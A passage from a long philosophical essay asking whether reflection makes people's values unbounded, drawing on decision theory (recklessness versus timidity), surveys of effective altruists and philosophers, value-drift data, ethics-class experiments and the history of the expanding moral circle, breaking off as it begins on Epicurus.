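The linear person accepts every swap and almost certainly dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, which means giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently better. The bounded person stops after five swaps. She would refuse the sixth even if it offered 10^1,000 years, because she values no outcome above 1, and 1 multiplied by the sixth swap's probability is less than the expected value of what she has. This is timidity, which means sometimes refusing a larger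 prize, no matter how much larger, because it comes with a slightly lower probability.

The only way to avoid both timidity and recklessness is to hold that each swap is an improvement but the last ticket is no better than the first. This means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas prove that there is no fourth option. If a person isn't timid, some larger prize always makes up for a slight drop in probability, and a finite number of slight drops can take the probability from certainty to arbitrarily close to zero. If her preferences are also transitive, she prefers the last ticket to the first, so she is reckless.

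Timid people can reply that stopping after five swaps looks sensible, because 100,000 years is a very long time and it isn't obvious that a person should risk it for more. This reply is harder to defend when the prizes are other people's lives. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A timid person might think this at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number at all. The raffle could then improve in steps. After the first step, a winning ticket saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 otherwise. After the second, it saves 100,000 people 99% of the time and 998 otherwise.

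Each step multiplies the likely number of survivors by ten, while at most one more person dies in an unlikely case. After 1,000 steps, the raffle offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and saves no one otherwise. If the timid person's preferences are transitive, she must have refused at least one step.

Someone who puts a ceiling on how valuable a world can be may still bet on long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that life was just as good in the past, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. She can either modestly benefit everyone alive if the past was good, or benefit a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. If the past was good, the world is already so near the ceiling that helping everyone adds almost no value, so she may bet on the conspiracy.

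The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends the reckless view in *In defence of fanaticism*. He compares giving $2,000 to prevent malaria, which would save a life, with giving it to speculative research that has one chance in 10^100 of an enormous payoff. If the payoff is large enough, the research has the higher expected value, even if the malaria money would save a billion people. Wilkinson's own intuition favors the malaria donation, but he argues that a person who rejects every bet of this kind faces worse problems. Her choices may depend on distant events she can't affect, and she may have to stand by judgments that she knows she would give up if she learned more. The second problem is serious for anyone who wants to know what people would prefer with better information.

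Beckstead and Thomas add that our intuitions about such bets may be unreliable, since nobody can grasp the prizes and in real life an offer like the devil's would probably be a trick. Still, they think recklessness has troubling consequences. A reckless person prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff. Suppose our descendants are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible, and must choose between building a utopia and looking for ways to create infinite value anyway. If they were reckless, they would probably put nearly all their resources into the search, and keep doing so as they grew more certain that it would fail.

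Ignoring very small probabilities is a way to be timid without putting a ceiling on value. If the threshold is one in 100,000, the devil's customer stops once the chance of success gets that low. But the threshold then matters far too much, because creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below it would be no better than creating one life with a probability just above it.

Yudkowsky's best-known example of multiplying is a similar chain of harms. He thinks it would be worse for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in their eye than for one person to suffer 50 years of torture. *Shut Up and Multiply*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, calls the example contentious and mentions the claim that choosing the specks leads to circular preferences. The argument is that a slightly milder harm to vastly more people is always worse, and that enough such steps lead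 from torture to specks. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, defends Yudkowsky's verdict. Someone who disagrees can avoid circular preferences by capping how bad any number of specks can be, but must then hold, at some step in the chain, that no number of slightly milder harms would be worse.

### Doubt about the ceiling

A thoughtful person might still be unsure whether value has a ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas address this kind of uncertainty by applying Harsanyi's theorem to moral theories instead of people. Suppose she and every theory she takes seriously rank prospects by expected utility, and she never goes against a preference that all the theories share. Then her utility must be a weighted sum of theirs, with a positive weight on each.

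Even a small doubt about whether value is bounded would be enough to make her want almost everything there is. If one of the theories is linear and gets a weight of only one millionth, her utility for r units might be 0.999999r/(r + 1) + 0.000001r. At 99 units, nearly all of her utility comes from the bounded part. At a billion units, the bounded part contributes about 1 and the linear part 1,000.

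She can resist this by rejecting expected utility for handling moral doubt. Some philosophers think she should simply follow the theory she finds most likely, and others deny that there are interesting rules for what to prefer when one is unsure what is valuable. Beckstead and Thomas accept that their result might be an objection to using expected utility here rather than a reason to be reckless.

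Coherence alone therefore doesn't settle whether value is bounded. Bounded preferences can satisfy all the standard axioms, and unbounded ones can satisfy them for every gamble with finitely many outcomes. Choosing between them means deciding whether it is harder to believe that a stranger's life matters less because distant galaxies are full of people, or that a good world is worth giving up for one chance in 10^100 of a sufficiently better one.

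## Are effective altruists people whom reflection changed?

If consistency doesn't settle how much large numbers should matter, it may help to look at people who have spent years thinking about the question. The obvious group is effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can. In one sample of 226 of them, 48% thought existential risk or the long-term future was the most important cause, 34% chose global poverty and 12% chose animal welfare.

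Effective altruists' concern looks like what the growth hypothesis predicts. They care about strangers, animals and future people, they compare how many are affected, and some say they were persuaded by an argument. Nearly all of those devoted to reducing existential risk find extinction uniquely bad without being prompted, whereas most of the public does not. If reflection gave effective altruists these values, other people might reach the same values by reflecting as much. But this doesn't follow if effective altruists had the values all along, or if reflection changed them only because they were unusual to begin with.

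### Two traits that seldom go together

Psychologists who studied what attracts people to effective altruism found two separate traits. Expansive altruism is a willingness to spend one's own money or time helping others, even people who are far away and arouse little emotion. Someone with this trait agrees, for example, that she would make significant sacrifices for needy people she will never meet, and that suffering matters about equally whatever the species. Effectiveness-focus is a willingness to choose whatever does the most good, even if that means not helping someone. Someone with this trait agrees that helping one person is less valuable than helping two, and that we should usually help the larger of two groups even if it seems unfair.

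Among Americans recruited online, the correlation between expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus was only 0.23, so each trait explains about 5% of the variation in the other. People high in expansive altruism gave away more money. Effectiveness-focus hardly predicted how much people gave, but it did predict whether they would rather help many statistical victims than one identified victim. Roughly, expansive altruism is about who counts and how much weight they get, and effectiveness-focus is about whether it matters how many are helped. Reflection could increase either one without the other.

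Participants rated each statement from 1 to 7. Of the 226 effective altruists, 81% averaged at least 5 on both traits, compared with 14% of 534 Americans and 6% of 96 New York University students. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers built the questionnaire. They dropped statements that didn't predict interest in effective altruism, so it is not very surprising that effective altruists agree with the remaining ones.

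### People who gave an organ to a stranger

*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compares effective altruists with other unusually generous people. It draws on a survey of 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger (nearly always a kidney), and 176 members of the public with similar demographics. The effective altruists came from the movement's online groups and from Peter Singer's followers on Twitter. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (2026), by the same team, analyses the participants' thinking and feeling.

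On average, the effective altruists reported giving about 16% of their income to charity, the organ donors 10% and the controls 4%. The shares reported by the effective altruists varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, so the average describes few of them well.

The team also used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*. Utilitarians think we should always do whatever produces the most well-being overall, and the scale measures two attitudes that follow from this. Impartial beneficence means treating everyone's well-being as equally important, even when this requires great personal sacrifice. Instrumental harm means accepting serious harm to a few people when it helps many more.

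The table shows how each group of altruists compared with the controls.

| | Effective altruists | Organ donors |
|---|---|---|
| Moral concern for friends and family | Lower | No clear difference |
| Moral concern for outsiders and stigmatized people | Higher | Higher |
| Impartial beneficence | Higher | Higher |
| Instrumental harm | Higher | Not higher |
| Effectiveness-focus | Higher | Lower |
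| Choosing the more effective of two charities | Higher | Higher |
| Empathic concern | No clear difference | Higher |
| Resisting tempting wrong answers to puzzles | Higher | Lower |

The organ donors show that people can become impartial without a doctrine of maximizing. They cared less than the controls about effectiveness as a principle, yet they picked the more effective charity more often when their choices could decide where a real dollar went. They also cared as much about their friends and families as the controls did, while the effective altruists cared less about those close to them than either other group. If reflection produced the effective altruists' values, it may have made them more impartial partly by reducing their concern for the people close to them.

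The results on instrumental harm suggest that utilitarian theory might lead people to accept such harm. Kahane and colleagues found that the two utilitarian attitudes were independent in the general public but closely linked among moral philosophers. Utilitarian theory derives both from a single principle, so someone who adopts the theory for consistency has to accept the harm along with the beneficence. The effective altruists scored almost a full standard deviation above the controls on instrumental harm, although the movement's founding texts reject it. But people who already held both attitudes may have been more likely to take up moral philosophy or join the movement. Law and colleagues add that some effective altruists may endorse harm to signal what kind of thinker they are, without intending to act on it.

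Law and colleagues found in their survey that reasoning and empathy each predicted impartial or effective helping when they controlled for the other. Effective altruists did better than controls on most reasoning tests, and organ donors had more empathy, but in all three groups, more empathy went with more expansive altruism. Among both effective altruists and organ donors, people with more empathy and people with better reasoning chose effective charities more often. These results don't support the view of many writers that reason is the source of impartial concern and empathy is an obstacle to it.

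Effective altruists who scored higher on reasoning reported giving a smaller share of their income. The researchers suggest that reasoning may draw attention to other uses for the money, and some of these people may be saving to give later. Among controls with little empathy, better reasoning went with less focus on effectiveness, while among those with a lot of empathy it went with more. This result was exploratory, but if it holds up, the same improvement in reasoning could move two people in opposite directions, depending on how much they cared at the start.

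### How selection could produce the same numbers

All of these comparisons measure people after they joined the movement or donated an organ, so they can't separate change from selection. A made-up example shows that selection alone could produce a large difference. Suppose 1,000 Americans hear about effective altruism, and 140 of them already average 5 or more on both traits, as in the online sample. Half of those 140 join, and so do 2% of the other 860. The movement gains 70 people who meet that threshold and about 17 who don't, so about 80% of its new members meet it. That is close to the 81% in the real sample, even though nobody in the example changed their mind.

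There is some evidence for this kind of selection. When people in the online sample read a short summary of effective altruism, those who scored higher on either trait agreed with it more and wanted to learn more about it. The researchers doubted that brief, cheap interventions could change people's moral motives and suggested that the movement look for people who were already sympathetic.

Selection probably isn't the whole explanation, though. One effective altruist who read the results agreed with the statements but wasn't sure he would have before joining the movement. The researchers replied that involvement probably raises people's scores, especially on effectiveness-focus.

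Effective altruists also differ from other people partly in what they know. Caviola, Schubert and Greene, in *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism* (2021), report that ordinary people think the best charities fighting global poverty are about 1.5 times as effective as typical ones, while experts think they are about 100 times as effective. Many people switch to a more effective charity once they learn that low administrative costs are a poor guide to how much good a charity does. Full information would bring these people closer to effective altruists without changing what they care about.

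Information would do less to change people who see charity as a matter of personal taste. They often choose the cause that appeals to them most even after learning that another does more good. They aren't mistaken about the facts, so any change would have to come from an argument that giving shouldn't depend on taste.

Selection and change may also work together. In a reply to an essay on maximizing by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, one member of the movement said that it tends to attract people who care a lot about consistency and follow arguments wherever they lead. Reflection might change these people's values, while the same arguments left most others unmoved. Whether everyone's idealized preferences would resemble theirs depends on why they follow arguments so readily. If this readiness is part of reasoning well, idealization would give it to everyone. If it is a taste for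 simple principles over particular attachments, giving it to everyone would replace other people's values with those of an unusual minority. Experiments that randomly assign people to hear a moral argument avoid the problem of selection, but they usually follow people for a much shorter time than people spend in a movement.

### Who keeps giving

If people had adopted their altruistic values after careful reflection, we might expect those values to last. Value drift is a change in a person's commitments over time, and effective altruists mostly use the term for altruistic commitments that fade.

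Joey Savoie, who had worked for four of the movement's organisations, tracked 38 people he had met in his first year as an effective altruist. He reported the results in *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift* (Savoie, 2018). Sixteen had been giving about half their income or making a comparable commitment, such as putting the movement first in most major decisions. Five years later, nine still were. Of the 22 who had been giving about 10% or the equivalent, eight still were. Nobody had moved from the lower group to the higher one.

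Most of those he talked to had been very confident that they would stay altruistic. Their reasons for cutting back varied, but many had started a job, moved, married or had children. These events can be relevant to reflection even though they don't refute any argument for helping strangers. Someone who has a child may find out how much family is worth to her, and full-information theories count that kind of acquaintance as an improvement.

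Savoie's figures come from one man's contacts, and later estimates were lower for people closer to the centre of the movement. Benjamin Todd's *More empirical data on value drift* (2020) reviewed six sources. About ten of the 69 people who attended a 2014 retreat had dropped out six years later, but only one of the 24 speakers had. Todd guessed that about 10% of highly engaged members with strong social ties to the movement would become less involved within five years, compared with 40% of people who had pledged to give but had little other contact with it. He was measuring involvement, and people can leave a movement but keep the values that led them to join.

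Todd expected social integration to matter more than anything else to people's commitment. If he was right, many people's commitment depends on being around other effective altruists as well as on the arguments, even though an argument for saving strangers is no weaker when nobody nearby believes it. But conviction could also lead to social integration, because the people most convinced by the arguments may be the ones who take jobs in the movement and make friends there.

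The largest source of data is a pledge to give at least 10% of one's income for life to highly effective charities. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that people stop keeping the pledge sooner than the organisation had estimated, but those who keep it give more over time. Incomes usually rise with age, so the larger gifts may not mean that they care more. In earlier figures, only about 30% of pledgers still recorded donations on the organisation's website after five years. That understates how many kept the pledge, because it doesn't require people to record donations, and at least one person kept it for ten years while reporting hardly any.

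People who first take a temporary pledge and then commit for life keep their pledge much longer than the average pledger. They knew from experience what giving costs them when they committed, so their choice is closer to an idealized preference than a promise made after reading a book is. The temporary pledge also filters out people who found giving difficult, which would improve retention even if nobody learned anything from it.

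### A conversion and a retreat

First-person accounts show how a change happens better than statistics do, though they are weaker evidence of how common it is. In *Effective altruism in the garden of ends* (2022), Tyler Alterman describes his conversion to effective altruism and his later retreat. In 2013 he was living happily in New York, making art and dancing, when he searched online for ways to make a difference and found Singer's work. He then read an article that put the cost of saving a child's life at about $800 and proposed using dead children as a unit of currency.

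Alterman looked for a way to avoid the conclusion and found none. He could raise $800 in a couple of hours, so he decided that watching a film instead made him a murderer. He worked 12 to 14 hours a day, stopped making art, gave up his hope of becoming a father and came to value people only for what they could contribute.

The argument clearly changed how he lived, but he was already looking for something like it. He writes that since childhood he had focused on people near him because everyone else's needs overwhelmed him. On this account, he already cared about strangers, and the argument mainly took away his way of avoiding that concern.

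A few years later he was losing motivation, so he allowed himself films, poems and a relationship, reasoning that they would make him more productive. This didn't work, and he eventually wanted to die. He recovered after asking where his sense of obligation came from. He found no source outside himself, only his own desire to see others flourish, and he saw no reason to rank that desire above his desires to love, dance and make art. He compares these desires to food, drink and sleep, all of which a person needs.

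Someone who defends Alterman's earlier view could say that exhaustion changed his mind. One commenter argued that he had been right the first time, since his own experiences matter no more than anyone else's. Another pointed out that he had had a serious gut condition, though Alterman replied that his depression began about nine months before it. He also admitted that he often stops holding his new view when he sees extreme suffering, such as a barefoot woman with an open wound on the Berlin underground. So he has reached different answers in different conditions, and it isn't obvious which were best for reflection.

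He compares helping with food and sleep, which suggests that helping had become a satiable want, as sleep is for people who have had enough of it. But he may only mean that he has to divide his time between helping and other things he values. He could still think that the thousandth child matters as much as the first while refusing to spend every hour on saving children.

### Moderation out of doubt

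Karnofsky argues against maximizing for a different reason. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (Karnofsky, 2022), he says he long thought the goal of doing the most good possible was beyond criticism, but has changed his mind. He argues that maximizing one thing means sacrificing everything else to it, which is a terrible idea for anyone who isn't sure it is the right thing. Effective altruists can't define or measure the good they want to maximize, and they disagree about it. Some think a future with more people is better, and others think almost the opposite.

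Karnofsky thinks that most effective altruists avoid the danger because they are "reasonable, non-fanatical human beings" with mixed values. By his description, they talk about maximizing more than they practise it. They take a job with an unusually good mission, give an unusual amount, perhaps stop eating meat, and otherwise live much as they would have anyway. (He became less reassured after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, founded by one of the movement's biggest donors, collapsed later that year.)

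This kind of moderation tells us little about whether their wants are satiable. Someone with linear values who suspected that she had the wrong measure of the good would also hold back. In reply to Karnofsky, the member who mentioned consistency suggested less flattering causes of moderation, such as wanting to be liked, to have a normal life and to avoid looking strange. Idealization might remove some of these motives, in which case we would expect more maximizing. But it would also have to remove the wish to seem hardcore, which Karnofsky sees in some parts of the movement and which encourages maximizing.

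### High scores are compatible with a ceiling

Even if reflection had given effective altruists all their values, we couldn't tell from any of the questionnaires whether those values were bounded. Suppose a woman values saving n people at n/(n + 1,000), wherever they live and whoever they are. She always prefers to help the larger group and would make large sacrifices for strangers. She could agree strongly with every statement about effectiveness and impartiality. Yet saving 99,000 people would give her 99% of the value she could ever get from saving lives.

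Moral expansiveness has the same limitation, because it measures whom a person cares about and how much. Giving a kidney reveals even less about how someone's concern changes as they give more, since nobody can safely give a second one. A donor who felt afterwards that she had done her share would look the same in the data as one who wished she could give more.

The 10% pledge doesn't distinguish between the possibilities either. Someone would give a constant share of her income if her private and altruistic values were both logarithmic. A person with linear altruism might also promise a constant share if she thought a simple, moderate rule would attract more donors.

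Researchers could learn more by asking effective altruists which future population is halfway in value between ten billion lives and ten trillion. To find out whether reflection had changed their answers, researchers would have to ask newcomers who hadn't yet heard most of the arguments, then ask the same people again several years later, including those who had left the movement.

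## Do philosophy and moral argument make people's concern grow?

Effective altruists chose their movement, so experiments that randomly assign arguments are better evidence of how moral argument affects people in general. Professional philosophers are also worth examining because they have spent years hearing the arguments on every side. Some thinkers expect such reasoning to push people in a particular direction.

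### Two predictions about reasoning

Singer made the best-known case that reasoning widens people's concern in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He compared reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it may have to go further than they intended. A man who takes the largest share of his group's food can't justify this to the others by saying that it benefits him, since any of them could give the same reason. He needs a reason they could accept, and such a reason can't treat his interests as special. Outsiders would likewise not be convinced by "they are my people" as a reason for favoring the group. Singer thought this reasoning leads to equal consideration for every being that can suffer or enjoy life.

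In *Moral Tribes* (2013), the psychologist Joshua Greene compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick emotional reactions, which work well in familiar situations. The manual mode is slow deliberation, which weighs costs and benefits. His favourite example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people's first reaction is that pushing him is wrong. Greene thinks deliberation favours the greater good, which here means saving the five.

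If Singer is right, we would expect people who reason more about ethics to care about more kinds of beings, and if Greene is right, we would expect them to be more willing to sacrifice one life to save several. Both changes could occur even if concern has a ceiling, so observing them would not show whether it has one.

### What philosophers believe

PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives the views of 1,785 philosophers in 2020. About 31% accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, which judges acts only by their consequences. Deontology, which holds that some duties bind us even when breaking them would do more good, got 32%, and virtue ethics, which starts from good character, got 37%. (Respondents could choose more than one.)

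Among the philosophers surveyed, 63% would divert a trolley onto a side track where it kills one person instead of five. Only 22% would push a man off a footbridge to save five, and 56% would not. Most philosophers accept trading one life for five in some cases, but training in moral argument hasn't led most of them to accept it whenever it would save more lives.

The trend among individual philosophers doesn't favour Greene's prediction either. Those who answered both this survey and a similar one eleven years earlier, in 2009, seem to have moved slightly away from prioritizing the greater good. Their support for consequentialism fell by about four percentage points relative to the other two theories, and their support for refusing to divert the trolley rose by about six points on the same measure.

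The PhilPapers survey had no question on population ethics, so we can't tell from these answers how many philosophers think extra happy lives keep adding value. Consequentialism is compatible with any of the curves, since a consequentialist can hold that the value of good consequences levels off.

The survey did include a rare direct question about a private want that might be satiable. Asked whether they would choose immortality, 45% of the philosophers who answered said yes and 41% said no. A philosopher who says no may expect that life would eventually stop being worth living, or may just dislike the idea of being unable to die. A yes is even harder to interpret, because someone who places a low ceiling on the total value of extra years would still choose to live forever if every further year added something. The answers do show that philosophers don't converge on either wanting endless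 life or eventually having had enough of it.

### What ethicists think and what they do

Ethicists are a better test of Singer's prediction than philosophers in general. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 ethicists at American universities with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked the professors for their views on various acts, then about their own behavior.

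| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think regularly eating mammals' meat is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Think giving 10% of income to charity is good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Share of income a typical professor should give | 5.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Share of income they gave in 2008 | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Think not registering as an organ donor is bad | 60% | 56% | 42% |
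| Are registered as organ donors | 68% | 65% | 69% |

(The two rows on shares of income leave out people who answered zero.)

Ethicists' opinions fit Singer's prediction. They were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to disapprove of eating mammals, and they thought people should give more to charity. Their behavior differed much less. More of them reported eating no mammal meat (27%, against 13% of professors outside philosophy), but they gave about the same share of their income to charity. The small difference in what the groups ate at their last evening meal could be due to chance.

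Schwitzgebel and Rust also promised half of the people they contacted a $10 donation to a charity of their choice for completing the survey. The offer made no difference to ethicists, 59% of whom replied either way. Among other philosophers, it raised the response rate from 59% to 67%.

One explanation is that reflection helps ethicists find out what is right but doesn't motivate them to do it. Another is that reflection mostly supplies justifications for what people were going to do anyway, though this fits poorly with the fact that so many ethicists say eating meat is wrong but still eat it. On the first explanation, whether reflection has changed an ethicist's preferences depends on what we count as a preference. If she thinks eating pork is wrong, eats it and wishes she didn't, Yudkowsky would probably say that her volition is to stop. An AI that learned her values only from her shopping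 would conclude that she had no objection to pork.

The comparison assumes that ethicists were like other professors before they took up ethics. People who already worried about animals may have been more likely to choose the field, in which case even the difference in opinions is weak evidence about the effects of reflection. A later survey of 417 professors in German-speaking countries used the same questions and again found that ethicists behaved no better than their colleagues on most issues, and it found that they had more lenient views on some. The exception was meat, which ethicists condemned more and reported eating less. But the gap in meat-eating between the American and European samples was much larger than the gap between ethicists and other professors within either sample, so culture seems to influence what professors eat more than studying ethics does.

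### Philosophers answer differently when the order changes

Philosophers' opinions would be better evidence about idealized preferences if their training protected them from irrelevant influences. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether it does, using 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated how bad it would be to save five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it towards one person. They also rated saving the five by either pushing someone in front of the boxcar or dropping him through a trapdoor.

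Participants rated diverting the boxcar and pushing someone as equally bad 24% of the time when they read about diverting first, and 45% of the time when they read about pushing first. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else, including philosophers who said they were experts on these cases or said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment.

Wording had an even larger effect. Participants could save some of the people threatened by a disaster for certain or gamble on saving all of them. Among the philosophers, 79% gambled when the researchers described the outcomes by how many people would "die", but only 32% did when the same outcomes were described by how many would "be saved".

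The experiment also tested deliberation directly. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and the researchers encouraged them to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but order and wording influenced them just as much. They also judged pushing and dropping someone more harshly than the other participants did. This is the opposite of what Greene's claim predicts, although a minute or two of thought may be too little to change a strong emotional reaction.

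Schwitzgebel and Cushman's earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), found that the order of cases even affected which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. Their later experiment didn't reproduce that result for the main principle they tested. The effect of order on judgments about cases is better supported, and *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later research has confirmed it.

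A philosopher can waver about trolleys and still have good reasons for giving to charity, so these results don't show that philosophers' considered views about animals or poverty are arbitrary. But many arguments about whether large numbers matter also rest on intuitions about strange cases, so philosophers who read about the Repugnant Conclusion before the drowning child might end up with different views from those who read them in the opposite order.

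### A class on eating meat

Experiments with students avoid the problem that people who choose to study ethics may already differ from those who don't. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat factory-farmed meat, and the other read an article by Singer arguing that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries instead of giving it to charities that save lives. Each group discussed its article for 50 minutes and could watch a related video. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change in what students bought, while Cokelet and Singer expected them to buy less meat.

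About a week later, the researchers sent the students an anonymous questionnaire. Of those who had studied meat, 43% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The researchers also obtained records of 13,642 purchases by 495 of the students at campus restaurants. Before the discussion, 52% of each group's purchases of at least $4.99 included meat. Afterwards, it fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity.

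Meat purchases therefore fell by about an eighth, a larger effect on conduct than the surveys of ethicists would lead us to expect. Several things limit what we can conclude from it:

- **Other influences.** The teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were all vegetarians, and they knew what the researchers were testing. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% to 59% depending on the assistant, so students may have responded to the person as well as the argument.
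- **Another measure.** The researchers also sent students $10 vouchers for a restaurant with well-advertised vegan dishes. Only a third of the students used them, and about 10% of the users in each group bought a meal without meat or fish.
- **Time.** For most students, the purchase records end less than two months after the discussion.

A follow-up study, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer's *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, gave similar results. In it, 730 students read and discussed the article on meat, and half of them also watched a film with footage from factory farms. According to Faunalytics' summary of the same title, 34% of students pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat. Meat appeared in 32% of the pledgers' larger purchases, compared with 47% for students who didn't pledge and 53% for students outside the class. The pledgers may already have been eating less meat,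 in which case the gap between them and the others overstates the class's effect.

Students were less likely to pledge if their teaching assistant had revealed whether he or she was a vegetarian, even when the assistant was one. This makes it less likely that students were copying a vegetarian they admired.

### Arguments for giving

In the first experiment, the students who read Singer's article on charity showed no sign of accepting its conclusion. They were less inclined than the students who had studied meat to say that they planned to avoid spending a lot on luxuries. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the students may have resented the challenge to their spending. But they may also have understood more vividly how much they would have to give up, since Singer counts restaurant meals as luxuries. If so, better information made them less willing to make the sacrifice, and a full-information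 theory would have to take this into account.

The two articles also differed in whether their demands had a limit. A student can fully meet the first article's demand by giving up factory-farmed meat, but Singer's argument about luxuries applies again to each additional $200. People might accept an argument for a limited change more readily than one with no stopping point, which would matter a great deal for the growth hypothesis. One pair of articles can't establish this, especially since the researchers asked students about luxuries and not about giving.

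Other evidence on giving is mixed. Schwitzgebel's earlier review, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found two economics studies on donations to student charities and two laboratory studies on honesty. Together they suggested that teaching ethics had no overall effect, but he thought the research too limited to support much of a conclusion. But Singer's drowning child argument increased donations in the experiment by Lindauer and colleagues. In *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, Schubert and Caviola (2024) conclude from research on moral arguments that they probably don't persuade everyone, but may persuade people who are already well disposed. They add that these people could gradually shift social norms, which might then win over others whom the arguments hadn't persuaded. If that happened, the wider public would care more about distant strangers, but mostly through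 conformity rather than reflection.

### Imagining that you could be anyone

Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested a different kind of reasoning in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (2019), using seven experiments with 6,261 participants. Some participants first considered what they would want if they didn't know which of the affected people they would be. In the footbridge case, for example, they imagined having an equal chance of being each of the six people. They would then have a five in six chance of surviving if someone pushes the man, and a one in six chance if no one does. Afterward, they answered the ordinary version of the question, in which they knew who was who.

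People who had done this exercise were more likely than others to favour the greater good in the footbridge case, a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars and a real choice between a more effective charity and a less effective one. This supports Greene's prediction more strongly than the 15-second delay counts against it, because the exercise gives people a specific way to be impartial.

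The experiment is much weaker evidence that reasoning leads to unbounded concern. Suppose the trolley threatens 500 people instead of five. Pushing the man now raises a participant's chance of survival from one in 501 to 500 in 501, a gain of 99.6 percentage points, compared with 67 when five people were on the track. With five million, the gain would be almost 100 points, the maximum possible. Someone who judged the importance of a rescue by this gain would see hardly any difference between saving 500 people and saving five million. The exercise closely resembles the one Harsanyi used to define ethical preferences, which a person can also come close to satisfying.

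Talking with others can also make people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, though perhaps not because they reason better. In *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2022), Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami had groups of four or five people judge moral dilemmas privately, then together, and then privately again. The joint judgments favoured the greater good more than the private judgments made before or after. In a second experiment, people also felt less anxious during and after the discussion. The researchers suspect that sharing a decision relieves the stress of breaking a moral rule. If so, it's hard to say whether the group's verdict is closer to what its members would want on reflection, because stress can distort judgment but people may also want to keep their reluctance to kill.

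### Has the moral circle widened?

History may be better evidence than any experiment, because it covers centuries of argument. In 1869 the historian W. E. H. Lecky described concern spreading from the family to a class, a nation, all humanity and finally animals. Singer took the image of an expanding circle from him. Since Lecky wrote, countries around the world have outlawed slavery, given women the vote and passed laws against cruelty to animals. In each case, campaigners argued that the line between those who count and those who don't was arbitrary, much as Singer's account of reasoning predicts.

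Moral arguments were only one of many causes of abolition. Wars, economic change, religious revivals and political alliances also affected when and where slavery ended. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was not inevitable and that slavery could have remained widespread to this day. If he is right, a society could have gone on reasoning for centuries without extending its concern to enslaved people.

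The apparent growth of moral concern over history may also be partly an illusion. People judge the past by their own values, so earlier changes tend to look like steps towards those values. The essayist Gwern Branwen points out that the circle of concern has narrowed in some respects, since many societies once felt strong obligations to gods, dead ancestors and sacred animals. Defenders of Singer's view can reply that gods don't exist and the dead can't be hurt, so better information should remove these obligations. That reply is plausible, but it implies that reflection can remove beings from the circle as well as add them.

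Factory farming is the hardest fact for an optimistic reading to explain. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, and vast numbers of them live in crowded industrial sheds. The industry grew in the same decades that philosophers made the case for animals and many countries strengthened their laws against cruelty. Singer could answer that cheap meat and rising incomes explain this growth, and that consumers avoid thinking about how the animals live. The students who bought less meat after a single class give this answer some support. But nearly half of the philosophers in the 2020 survey, who have surely heard the arguments, still thought it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances.

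Even if argument caused every one of these historical changes, that would show only that reflection widens concern. The campaigns mostly demanded things that a society can fully provide. Once nobody is a slave, an abolitionist has what she campaigned for, and she doesn't need a trillion more free people to exist. Someone who wants to end factory farming could likewise be satisfied by a world with no farm animals.

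## Which traditions hold that reflection leads to contentment?

Several ancient traditions hold that people can get everything they want for themselves once they understand why they want it. These traditions are the most developed versions of the contentment hypothesis, because each explains how people come to want without limit and how understanding stops this.

### Epicurus on wants that nothing could satisfy

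Epicurus, who taught in Athens around 300 BC, sorted desires into three kinds. Some are natural and necessary, such as a hungry person's desire for food. Others are natural but unnecessary, such as the desire for delicious food. The rest are empty and come from false beliefs. In *Principal Doctrines*, he holds that natural wealth is limited and easy to get, while the wealth of empty desires "recedes to an infinite distance".

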